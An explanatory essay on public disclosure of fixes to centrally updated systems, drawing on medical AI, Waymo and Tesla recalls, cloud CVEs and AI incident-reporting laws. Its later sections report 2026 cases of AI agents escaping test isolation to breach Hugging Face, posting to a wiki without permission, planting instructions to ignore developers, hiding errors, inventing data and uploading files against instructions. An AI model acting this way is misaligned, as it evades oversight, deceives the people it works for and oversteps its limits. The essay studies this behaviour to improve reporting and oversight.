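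Without the rule, a hospital that wants the information will have to ask for it. Nonalgorithmic recommends writing the 31 items into the purchase contract and requiring them again with every update. A large hospital system may get this, but a rural hospital has much less bargaining power. *HHS details takeaways from sweeping AI request for information* (Olsen, 2026) reported that in June 2026, four months before the repeal, the health sector had asked the government for help evaluating AI tools.

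Nonalgorithmic also advises hospitals to record how often staff overrule a model. Its example is a Medicare pilot in which AI helps decide whether to approve treatments in advance. In Texas, the AI approved 62 percent of requests, and the figure rose to 84 percent after clinicians reviewed the rest. Hospitals can keep such counts at little cost and without a statistician, but the counts reveal mistakes only in cases that somebody reviews. If clinicians look only at the requests the AI did not approve, they won't discover wrong approvals, just as nurses who respond only to alerts won't discover the sepsis cases a model missed.

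### Changes the FDA approves in advance

The FDA can require more for models that count as medical devices. A manufacturer normally needs a new review before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Since a law passed in December 2022, the manufacturer can instead ask the FDA to approve a *predetermined change control plan*, which describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and what could go wrong. The manufacturer can then make those changes without another review. The changes may be the same for every customer or adapt the device to each hospital.

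In guidance issued in December 2024, the FDA recommends that manufacturers state in the device's labeling that such a plan exists and that updates may change how the device performs. After an update, the labeling should describe the change, the device's current performance, and how the manufacturer will inform users. The guidance is not binding, but the law allows the FDA to require labeling needed for safe use, and a notification if a device does not function as intended under the plan.

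A hospital that receives this information is better off than the Claude Code users who had to guess what had changed. But the labeling gives performance in the manufacturer's tests, so it leaves the same gap as Epic's first figures. An unforeseen fault may also need a repair that the plan does not include. And the arrangement does not cover many of the prediction tools inside electronic records, because they fall outside the FDA's device review. HTI-5 therefore leaves some models with neither a federal label nor an FDA plan.

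### Testing for hospitals that cannot do it alone

A small hospital can have too few patients for a useful test, even if it has a capable analyst. At Emory's rate, 1,000 visits would include about 35 cases of sepsis. If the model caught 21 of them, its true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 44 to 76 percent. Epic might replace the model before the hospital had collected enough cases for a precise estimate.

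In 2024, the Coalition for Health AI, an association of health systems and technology companies, proposed certifying a network of laboratories that would test models for many hospitals. Such a laboratory would be independent of the vendor and could catch a model that performs badly everywhere. But it would test the model on its own patient data, and the sepsis studies suggest that those results would only partly predict how well the model works at another hospital.

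The 2026 sepsis study used a more promising design, although it was done for research. Each health system ran the same analysis on its own records, and the researchers combined the results without sharing any patient data. A group of small hospitals could do the same, with one team writing the code and explaining the results. Ten hospitals with 35 cases each would have 350 in total, which would reduce the margin of error for average sensitivity from about 16 percentage points to about 5. Each hospital would still need someone to check that its data were in the right form and decide how to respond to a bad result.

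Pooling data across hospitals can hide one where the model works badly, because the average can still be good. That hospital could review its own missed cases one by one. It might have only 14 in a year, which is too few for reliable statistics, but a doctor and a nurse could read them all in an afternoon and might notice that half of the patients were on the cancer ward.

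## Vehicle recalls and cloud flaws: public records of remote fixes

Carmakers can now repair many faults by updating their cars' software wirelessly, much as an AI provider repairs a hosted model. But in the United States, a carmaker that repairs a safety defect this way must still describe the defect in a public report. Since 2024, Microsoft and Google have also published notices about serious security flaws that they have already repaired on their own servers. Such records can help outsiders check a remote fix, as a school district and a federal agency have tried to do with vehicles.

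### What a defect report contains

The federal rule *49 C.F.R. Part 573—Defect and Noncompliance Responsibility and Reports* requires a manufacturer to report a vehicle defect within five working days after it or the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) determines that the defect affects safety. The first version has to identify the manufacturer, the vehicles and the defect, and other details can follow once available. A complete report also estimates how many vehicles have the defect, gives a chronology of the events behind the decision, and describes the remedy. The manufacturer normally has to notify the owners too, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Notification pursuant to a manufacturer's decision*.

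The five days start with the decision, so a manufacturer can repair a fault long before reporting it. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, has done this several times.

| Fault in Waymo's software | Vehicles | When Waymo installed the fix | When it reported the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars hit chains and gates | 1,212 | November 7 to December 26, 2024 | May 12, 2025 |
| Cars passed stopped school buses | 3,067 | November 5 to 17, 2025 | December 10, 2025 |
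| Cars moved off despite police hand signals | 4,488 | Before it filed the report | November 2026 |
| Cars entered closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | No final fix yet | November 2026 |

NHTSA had been looking into the collisions with chains and gates since May 2024. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) states that the company decided on a recall in May 2025 "to fulfill relevant regulatory reporting obligations". By then every car had been running the new software for more than four months.

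### The robotaxis that passed school buses

The school bus recall is the most useful of the four because outsiders have had a year to watch what happened after the fix. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes an old feature that makes a car move out of the way when it is blocking a bus or another priority vehicle. The feature had not caused cars to pass stopped school buses before August 20, 2025, when Waymo released a version that predicted other road users' intentions in a new way. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking it, and the car drove on while the bus still had its red lights flashing or its stop arm out.

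In the first known case, on September 22, a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then went ahead too early. In October engineers investigated why such events had become more frequent, found the fault and wrote a fix. On October 30 a safety committee decided to release it ahead of the normal schedule. All the affected cars had it by November 17, and on December 2 Waymo's Safety Board decided to conduct a recall. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations related to the fault and no collisions.

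In its report on school buses, Waymo left the form's field for the cause blank, but its description of the defect explains the cause fairly well. Another robotaxi company could read it and test whether its own software ever prioritizes clearing the road over staying stopped. The report on chains and gates attributes the collisions to how the software detected the barriers or how it responded to them, which covers nearly every possible explanation. Both reports met the same legal requirement, but only the one on school buses would help an engineer elsewhere anticipate a related fault.

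Waymo owns all the cars, so it had no other owners to notify. It is also the provider, deployer and operator, so there is no customer whose staff could lose experience because of a central fix. School districts, the police and competitors are the outsiders with most reason to read the report.

Waymo's chronology of how it found the fault leaves out two things outsiders had already done. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* reports that NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025 after a media report about a bus in Atlanta, and that the school district in Austin, Texas, sent the agency a list of violations.

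### Checking the fix from outside

The Austin district had documented 19 cases of Waymo cars passing stopped school buses. Five of them came after November 5, when Waymo wrote to reassure the district about its software updates. According to the recall report, the new software reached the cars gradually over 12 days, so a car that passed a bus on November 10 might not have had it yet. The district also reported another violation, dated December 1, according to CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school-bus passings in Texas*. The gradual rollout doesn't explain that violation, because every affected car had the repair by then.

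The district could make this simple comparison without knowing how the software predicts the behavior of a bus. It needed its own dated list of failures and the date the provider finished the repair. The insurer in the earlier example had neither, so it could not have made the comparison.

On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a remedy was adequate. It covers 2,895 Waymo vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). NHTSA said most of the school bus incidents it had identified happened after November 17, 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

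This is weak evidence that the fix failed. The faulty software was in wide use for about nine weeks before Waymo finished replacing it, and NHTSA opened the query about 50 weeks later. If the agency's count covers the whole period and the weekly rate of incidents had stayed the same, about 85 percent of them would have come after the fix. If there had been 10 incidents before the fix and 15 after, most would have followed it even though the weekly rate had fallen by nearly three-quarters. Waymo's fleet also grew during the year, so the rate per car would have fallen further.

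Outsiders can't do this calculation with the real figures because NHTSA has marked the total as confidential. Waymo says it has received no citations since March, which is encouraging, but a car can pass a bus without getting a citation, as happened in the first known case.

Waymo's written description of the fix should help NHTSA find out what went wrong in the later incidents. Waymo stated that the new software no longer prioritizes moving out of the way over staying stopped for a school bus. If the records of a later incident show that a car still did this, the repair failed. If the car didn't recognize the bus, it has a different fault that the stated repair may not have addressed. If Waymo had written only that it had improved its cars' behavior around buses, nobody outside the company could tell these two faults apart.

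Public records also make repeated faults easier to see. According to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026), Waymo's report on closed freeway lanes listed eight incidents between October 1 and November 6, 2026, and three more on November 9. Nobody was hurt. But CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reports that Waymo had already recalled thousands of cars earlier in the year because some had driven past ramp-closure signs and into construction zones. In November, California banned the company's driverless cars from its freeways, citing their repeated entry into such zones. For now, Waymo is avoiding the danger by keeping its cars off freeways everywhere, but this does not repair the fault.

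### Tesla's Autopilot

Tesla sells its cars, so its customers are more like deployers. Autopilot steers the car and adjusts its speed, but the driver has to keep paying attention. NHTSA investigated crashes in which drivers relied on Autopilot too much, and identified at least 13 fatal ones in which foreseeable misuse apparently played a role.

On December 12, 2023, Tesla filed a defect report covering all its models with Autopilot, about two million cars, and stated that the system's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". Tesla did not agree with NHTSA's findings, according to Electrek (2024), so this recall may be closer to the compelled ones, which carmakers seem to learn less from. Teslarati quotes the remedy, a software update with more prominent visual alerts, a simpler way to switch the steering function on and off, and more checks on whether the driver is attentive.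 Drivers who repeatedly failed these checks would lose access to the steering function.

An outsider with a car can test most of these promises. NHTSA compared Autopilot before and after the update with the camera obscured and found no difference in when driver warnings began, according to PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024).

In April 2024, less than five months after Tesla's filing, NHTSA opened a recall query. The opening notice, *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024), lists 20 crashes after the update. That number can't show whether the remedy worked, since some crashes would be likely among two million cars even if it did. The camera test is better evidence because it held the situation constant and changed only the software, although it examined just one part of the remedy.

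NHTSA raised two further concerns that would also apply to AI services. First, owners had to opt in to part of the remedy, and drivers could easily reverse it, so some of the protection depended on whether they knew about it and wanted it. Second, Tesla had sent out other updates that seemed to address the same safety problem but were not part of the recall. The recall report alone therefore gave an incomplete history of the repairs.

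Manufacturers also have to file quarterly progress reports. By January 2026, 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 cars (98.8 percent) had received the update, according to Tesla's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). This figure measures how many cars installed the update, not whether it had any effect on drivers. Nearly 24,000 cars still had the old software two years after the recall. That is bad for safety, but it lets an investigator compare the old and new versions. With a hosted model, an outsider can do this only while the provider keeps the old version available.

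NHTSA appears not to have published a conclusion by early December 2026, more than two and a half years after opening the query. A written remedy gave the agency something definite to test, but owners still don't know whether the remedy was good enough.

### Numbers for flaws that no longer exist

Computer security has a different kind of public record. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) program gives a security flaw a number, such as CVE-2024-35260, so that people discussing the flaw can be sure they mean the same one. Microsoft is one of the organizations that can assign these numbers.

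For a long time, flaws in cloud services, which run on the supplier's own servers, were not given numbers. Microsoft's *Toward greater transparency* (2024) explains that suppliers disclosed such flaws only if customers had to act, because they assumed that customers with nothing to install needed no further information. Gupta, Microsoft's head of security response, also wrote in *Anatomy of a cloud service security update* (2022) that the company kept its notices "as targeted as possible", partly to give customers time to act before a flaw became widely known. But this reason mostly stops applying once the supplier has repaired the only servers with the flaw.

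On June 27, 2024, Microsoft announced that it would number and publish critical cloud flaws even when customers had nothing to do. Google made a similar commitment that year, and HKU's *Critical 10/10 Microsoft Cloud Security Vulnerability Confirmed*, a security alert from a university IT office in Hong Kong, mentions both. New CVE rules had encouraged the change. They advise suppliers to publish a flaw if it could cause significant harm or if somebody else needs to act or assess their risk, so a serious flaw qualifies even after the supplier has repaired it for everyone. The rules say suppliers "should" do this but don't require it.

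Critics might call such notices noise, since a security team already has to decide which of the month's patches to install first. Reading about a flaw that is already fixed takes time and may distract the team from one it still has to fix. The nuclear utilities had a similar problem with thousands of event reports, and INPO's staff sorted them. Microsoft limits its cloud notices to critical flaws, labels those that need no action, and lets customers filter them out. This is a sensible compromise, but a customer that filters out all of them learns no more than it did before 2024 unless it looks at them later.

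The main argument for telling customers about a cloud flaw that has already been fixed is that an attacker may have copied their data before the repair. A customer that hears about the flaw can check whether it used the service, search its logs for signs of an intruder, and decide whether it has to warn anyone. To search the right logs, the customer must have kept them and must know when the flaw existed, so a notice without those dates is much less useful.

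A notice can also prompt customers to prepare for the next flaw. Security Point Break (2026) summarized a batch of notices as "The platform got patched; the tenant [customer] didn't". One flaw was in Power Pages, which lets staff who are not programmers build public websites, often without the security team's knowledge. After reading the notice, the team could find out which sites exist and what data they expose.

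Customers can also use the notices to judge a supplier, but counting flaws can mislead them, because a supplier that publishes every serious flaw will look worse than one that hides them. Looking for the same kind of mistake in different products may be more informative. In May 2024 Microsoft repaired several flaws in Azure Machine Learning that involved server-side request forgery, in which an attacker tricks a server into sending requests on the attacker's behalf (Microsoft (2024)). A year later it disclosed a flaw of the same type in Power Apps, according to TechBriefly's *Microsoft confirms critical cloud vulnerabilities* (2025). A customer that noticed both could ask what Microsoft was doing to prevent this type of flaw across its products.

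Totals are hard to find, although Microsoft's labels should make it possible to count its own notices. TechBriefly describes a batch of at least four in May 2025, and Security Point Break covers eight critical ones in May 2026. There is little evidence that customers use these notices. The Hong Kong alert shows that at least one IT office passed the news on, but not that anyone there searched a log or changed a setting as a result. Researchers could survey customers of one affected service to find out whether they had done either.

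### What would carry over to a model fix

If the insurer's provider had to write a similar record about the misread dates, some fields would need little change, but others would fit a model badly.

| Field | Would it carry over? | Entry for the misread dates |
|---|---|---|
| Affected versions and dates | Yes | The model's name, and the first and last day of the five weeks |
| Description of the fault | Yes | Returns the wrong one of two dates in neighboring table cells |
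| Chronology | Yes | First complaint, diagnosis, overnight repair |
| Number affected | Partly | Requests that contained such tables, but not the claims wrongly rejected |
| Remedy | Partly | What the provider changed, and error rates before and after |
| Faulty component | Often not | The table-processing code, if the fault was there |

With the first two entries alone, the insurer could have used the dates to find the claims it decided in those five weeks and the description to pick out the forms to check again.

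The number affected is harder to state for a model. Waymo reported that 100 percent of the recalled systems had the school bus defect, but it mattered only when a car met a school bus. Similarly, every customer of the insurer's provider had the faulty model, but the fault harmed only those that sent it certain tables. The provider might be able to count those requests, but not the resulting harm.

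The remedy field is hard to fill in for a model because a fault may become rarer without disappearing. Microsoft could describe the cloud flaws of May 2025 as "fully mitigated", while Waymo said only that its update had "significantly reduced the likelihood" of collisions with chains and gates. A record of a model fix would be more useful if it included error rates on a defined set of cases before and after the fix.

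The field for the faulty component would sometimes work, because many faults in AI services are in the ordinary software around the model. Claude Code's deletion bug was in code that engineers could point to. STAR Labs lists a critical flaw from April 2026, with its own CVE number, in Azure AI Foundry, Microsoft's platform for building AI applications. But a fault that comes from training may be spread across billions of numerical weights, with no line of code to name. OpenAI could identify the training changes that had probably made GPT-4o flatter people, but not the part of the model responsible.

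Waymo's school bus report suggests that such a record can still be useful without identifying any line of code. It describes the change that triggered the fault and the situation in which the fault appeared, so outsiders have something to check. An AI provider could add a few test cases, such as invented claim forms with two dates side by side, along with the wrong and corrected answers. These would reveal no customer's data, and the insurer could rerun them on every later model.

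## AI incident reports: who receives them and who can read them

The insurer's provider was not required to document the misread dates. The European Union, California and New York have passed laws requiring AI companies to report worse failures. Such a report may contain much of what another deployer would want to know, but companies must send it to government offices, and the laws include little about who should learn of it next.

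### A report under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act has the most detailed rules. They apply to systems it classes as *high-risk*, including ones for hiring, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. Reading car insurance claims is probably not a high-risk use, so suppose instead that an employer uses a hosted system to sort job applications, and an update makes it rank applicants over 50 too low.

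Someone at the employer first has to notice the failure. *Article 26*, as published by the European Commission, requires an employer that deploys a high-risk system to monitor it, assign competent and trained people to oversee it, and keep the logs the employer controls for at least six months. If the employer has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must stop using it and tell the provider and the authorities. If it finds a *serious incident*, it must immediately tell the provider, and then the authorities. In draft guidance, the Commission interprets "immediately" as within 24 hours, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025).

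A serious incident is a failure that leads to death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights (such as age discrimination in hiring), or serious harm to property or the environment. The failure itself can be undramatic. According to Hunton, another law firm, the draft guidance counts misclassifications and significant drops in accuracy as possible malfunctions.

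The provider then reports to the authority in the country where the incident happened. The European Commission's *Article 73* gives the provider up to 15 days after it or the deployer learns of the incident, 10 days if someone has died, and two days if the incident disrupted critical infrastructure or was a widespread infringement. The first report can be incomplete. The provider must also investigate, assess the risk and correct the fault. The authority has seven days to take measures and must notify the Commission. In a discrimination case, it also informs the public bodies that protect fundamental rights.

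Nobody in this chain has to tell a second employer that uses the same system, though that employer would probably find out if the authority ordered a recall. It is more likely to hear about the problem through Article 20 of the Act. In the original wording, a provider that has reason to think its system breaks the Act's requirements must correct it and inform distributors and, where applicable, deployers. If the system presents a risk, the provider must also investigate the causes with the deployer that reported it, and explain the fault and the correction to the authorities. The first employer could therefore learn much more than the second, which might receive only a short notice that the provider had corrected something.

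Article 73 also requires a provider to inform the authorities before it alters the system during an investigation in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. A provider that changed the ranking overnight, for example, could make the fault impossible to reproduce. This notice gives the authorities a chance to preserve evidence, but a deployer would still depend on its own logs. Six months of logs would have covered the five weeks of wrong dates at the insurer, but would have been gone by the time of the invoice trouble a year later.

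Most of these duties have not started. An amendment that took effect on July 27, 2026 delayed the start for uses such as hiring from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027, the National Law Review reported. For AI inside regulated products such as medical devices, deployers' duties begin on August 2, 2028, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*. The same unofficial site's *Article 73* lists August 2, 2026 as the start of the reporting rule itself, but that rule probably has little effect yet because it depends on high-risk rules that apply later.

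Some failures will still be reported elsewhere. For AI in medical devices, Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires reports only of breaches of fundamental rights, because medical device law has its own reporting system. A hospital that wanted to learn about a device's missed sepsis cases would have to look there.

### Reports on the most powerful models

The EU AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models powerful enough to pose what it calls systemic risk. Their providers must report serious incidents and possible corrections to the European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The Commission has published a template for these reports and does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

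A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, adds reporting deadlines, such as five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and 15 days for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The reports go to the authorities, not the public, as The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out.

California's SB 53 requires developers of frontier models, the most advanced ones, to report *critical safety incidents*. Sidhu and colleagues list four kinds. Three involve harm, such as a loss of control that causes death or injury. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Such deception can be reportable before anyone is hurt. The developer has 15 days to tell the state's Office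 of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

SB 53 also lets members of the public, including deployers, report such incidents. But it exempts developers' reports from the state's public records law. The office has to publish an anonymized summary every year from 2027. A deployer might learn from the summary that several models had deceived their developers, but not whether the model it uses was one of them.

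New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, uses California's definition of an incident and gives developers 72 hours to report one. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) states that the act also established an agency called DIGIT to monitor incidents and enforce the law. The governor's office has promised annual reports.

| Rule | Deadline | Who receives the report | What another deployer might see |
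|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | 2, 10 or 15 days | National authority, then the Commission | A notice from the provider, or a recall |
| EU code, general-purpose models | 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 15 for several other harms | AI Office and national authorities | Nothing directly |
| California, SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | State authorities | An anonymized yearly summary |
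| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours | State authorities | A yearly report |

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how the company meets the Californian and European rules, reflects these priorities. It lists customers' support tickets among the ways OpenAI may detect an incident, but its passage on external reporting does not mention customers. There, OpenAI promises to inform "appropriate authorities" and to consider whether other outreach is advisable.

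### OpenAI's incidents in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI models that should have been isolated during a security test reached the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In late May, one of OpenAI's teams had already seen an agent, a model working on its own, take part in an improvised message board and reach the internet without permission, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that an alert in June did not stop the tests either.

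On July 5, after the agents had overloaded an internal service, OpenAI opened a security incident. The leaders of the response did not know about the message board or realize its significance. Their staff closed one known weakness and rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the messages. The tests then resumed. By July 8 the agents had a new message board, and within days they were inside Hugging Face's systems.

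This resembles what happened at Babcock and Wilcox, where the people who knew about the danger worked for the same company as the people who could act on it. It also shows that a provider can repair a fault centrally without understanding it. The responders fixed the outage, which was the part they could see, but the behavior that caused it came back almost at once.

OpenAI has since set clearer rules for when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a test or let it restart. After the most severe alerts, responders should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Like Dunn's 50-degree rule, this is sensible because staff can follow it before they understand what is happening.

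Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16. OpenAI connected it to its own models on July 20 and said so publicly the next day. It later published a technical report and gave three outside researchers, from METR and Redwood Research, access to information about the incident. Platformer noted that no law had required OpenAI to publish so much detail. In August, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that two outside testing partners had identified further incidents in which its models went beyond the limits of a test.

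In September, outside researchers revealed that OpenAI's agents had written about 18,000 posts on a disused German-language wiki. The Next Web cited a Reuters report that the company's leadership had known about this for weeks. OpenAI said it had seen the Hugging Face breach as a security incident and the wiki as another example of *misalignment*, in which a model pursues something its developers did not intend. According to SiliconANGLE, OpenAI considered the wiki activity similar to behavior it had already described in its research.

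Existing laws might not have brought either episode to light. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the transparency laws passed so far in the United States would not cover these events. The wiki is the clearest case because it injured nobody. The Hugging Face breach is less clear because the agents evaded OpenAI's controls, but SB 53 would also require deception of the developer and a materially increased catastrophic risk. In Europe, The Next Web found that the wiki fits none of the code's categories cleanly, and that the reporting rules may not cover the internal model that carried out most of the Hugging Face breach.

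On September 9, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety requirements, according to Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026). In a letter to the company dated the same day, US Senator Blumenthal (2026) argued for mandatory independent audits. An audit could find incidents that a reporting duty alone would miss because the company overlooked them or prefers not to report them.

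### What a deployer could do with six published cases

A week later, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* introduced a voluntary process along with six reports. Any employee can flag a case, which safety and alignment teams then review. OpenAI aims to publish within six business days if a case is ready for disclosure and within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Complex cases, especially those involving other companies, can take longer. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that employees can appeal a decision not to publish to senior leadership.

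Fried and Sabin's summaries give readers enough detail to devise some checks, although several of the cases occurred during training or involved models that OpenAI had not released.

| What the models did | What a deployer could check |
|---|---|
| Added instructions to summaries of their own work, including to ignore the developer's messages | Whether its agents' saved summaries contain instructions that nobody gave |
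| Tried to hide mistakes and invent missing historical data | Whether the model says so when staff remove some data on purpose |
| Looked for exposed access keys, then made up earnings figures | Whether the model admits failure when a source is unavailable |
| Uploaded data and an image to public websites without asking the user | Whether network logs show uploads to outside sites |
| Exchanged answers through an internal software store during training | Very little, since the deployer has no part in training |
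| Uploaded a workbook to public websites despite instructions to use only local files | Whether its network blocks such uploads, whatever the instructions say |

The insurer would have good reason to run the last check, because its claim forms contain medical and financial details. It could do so without knowing why the models behaved as they did. The six cases are therefore quite useful for anticipating failures but less useful for auditing, since a deployer cannot rerun an unreleased model or compare it with a corrected one.

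The reports also came late. Two of the uploads happened in October 2025 and January 2026, and OpenAI published its reports on them on September 16. By then, a deployer that kept logs for only six months could no longer check whether its own agents had done the same in October. OpenAI described the six reports as covering behavior it had observed in the last six months, so it may have discovered the October upload long after it happened. The new targets would not prevent such a delay in discovery. If the six days begin only once OpenAI has decided that a case is ready, even a case it discovers early could wait a long time. A carmaker's five days similarly begin only when it or the regulator has determined that there is a safety defect.

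### Public databases

Deployers can search public collections of AI failures without waiting for a provider or a government. The AI Incident Database accepts submissions from anyone and includes events that nearly caused harm. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that gathers incidents from reputable news media. Both depend on someone noticing a failure and making it public, so neither would have contained the insurer's wrong dates.

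The OECD's July 2026 entry *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* shows what a deployer can expect from an incident report. According to its AI-written summary, several developers reported that the model had deleted files and databases without permission. A deployer could sensibly respond by making backups and limiting what its agents can delete. But the summary doesn't describe what the developers had asked the model to do, so it wouldn't help the deployer tell risky tasks from safe ones.

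The monitor also includes OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), which concerns a reorganization that had not caused any reported harm. The monitor labels it a hazard rather than an incident, which is reasonable for someone studying AI policy. But an operator who wants to know how a model fails would have to filter out such entries.

The causes of AI incidents are harder to find than the harms. The AI Incident Database has a classification for technical causes, which marks each one as known or potential. But Sidhu and colleagues report that none of the database's classifications covers every entry, so a search by cause will miss cases. Journalists usually cannot supply the cause, because the provider has the logs and the code.

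There is also no agreed way to count a fault that affects many customers at once. Sidhu and colleagues ask whether the same failure in many separate deployments of a model is one incident or many. Counting the insurer's fault once would hide how widespread it was, while counting it once per customer would make a single programming error look like many separate ones. The total matters less to a deployer than whether the entry describes the conditions well enough for the deployer to tell if it was affected.

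Researchers use the databases. MIT's AI Incident Tracker, for example, sorts incidents by cause and type of harm. It is much harder to find evidence that deployers change their work because of an entry. Providers may also feel pressure to improve when their failures become public, which would help deployers who have never opened a database.

### Reporting more widely

Matias and Zhang argue in their memo on New York's law that reporting should extend to every company between a model's developer and its users. Their main reason is that developers cannot observe incidents with *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run. The argument also applies to hosted models. The insurer's model provider could see the forms and the dates the model returned, but only the insurer could see that it had rejected valid claims as a result.

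Such a system would have to make reporting easy, because a deployer gains little from reporting a fault that it has already worked around. Matias and Zhang think the RAISE Act gives some companies an incentive to avoid reporting, and they propose infrastructure to reduce the burden of reporting. But easy reporting produces many reports, and somebody has to sort them, as INPO's staff did for the nuclear plants.

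Near misses are worth collecting because they are more common than harm and often have the same causes. A wrong date that a claims handler corrected in time was a near miss. Suppose a fault affects one request in 10,000. A deployer that sends 2,000 requests a month would encounter it about once every five months and might put it down to chance. Fifty similar deployers would together encounter it about ten times a month, enough for someone who sees all the cases to notice what they have in common.

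Other high-risk industries routinely collect reports of near misses, but Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for doing so in AI. The EU's definition of a serious incident excludes near misses, and SB 53 includes only one narrow kind. A duty to report near misses might have made OpenAI write up what its team saw in May. That report would have prevented the July breach only if someone had recognized its importance and passed it to the people running the tests, which was the step that failed.

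Sharing reports within a sector would make them easier to use. Insurers work with similar forms, so one insurer's description of a misread table could help another find the same error. A report sent to all the provider's customers has to be more general, and most of its readers would have no such forms. But insurers compete, and one that had wrongly rejected claims might not want its rivals to know. An independent body could remove the company's name before passing on the report, though in a small market readers may still guess it.

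Providers have good reasons to protect their training methods, and deployers have to protect their customers' data, but another deployer needs neither to learn from a failure. A record like the one outlined earlier for the misread dates would be enough, so secrecy is a weaker objection to sharing reports than it first appears. Confidential sharing may make companies more candid, but it keeps the information from people who were harmed, such as the claimants whose valid claims the insurer rejected.

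Those claimants also make liability a serious concern. A lawyer could use a frank report as evidence that the provider or the insurer made a mistake. The Commission's assurance that reporting is not an admission of wrongdoing helps with reports to the AI Office, but it may not reassure a company about what its customers will do with the same information. A law could prevent courts from treating the act of reporting as proof of fault while still letting claimants use the facts. Companies would then have somewhat less reason to stay silent, though a report could still reveal a mistake that a claimant might otherwise never have discovered.

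Misuse is the best reason to delay some reports. A dishonest garage that knew how the model misread invoices could arrange its prices so that it was overpaid. That danger ends once the provider has repaired the fault for everyone. A method models use to escape their controls can remain dangerous after a repair, because it may also work on newer models or on open-weight ones that nobody can repair centrally. OpenAI's framework allows the company to delay publication over security concerns, which is justified for such details. In the meantime, the company could tell deployers which behavior to look for, as it did in its six cases, without explaining how the models managed it.

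The quality of the reports is also a problem. Matias and Zhang warn that transparency will be unreliable until there are standards for reporting and analyzing incidents. They also argue that models trained by rewarding successful results have an incentive to mislead testers and incident investigators, and that researchers do not yet have reliable ways to limit this. An investigator who asks a model why it deleted a database should therefore check the answer against logs that the model could not alter.
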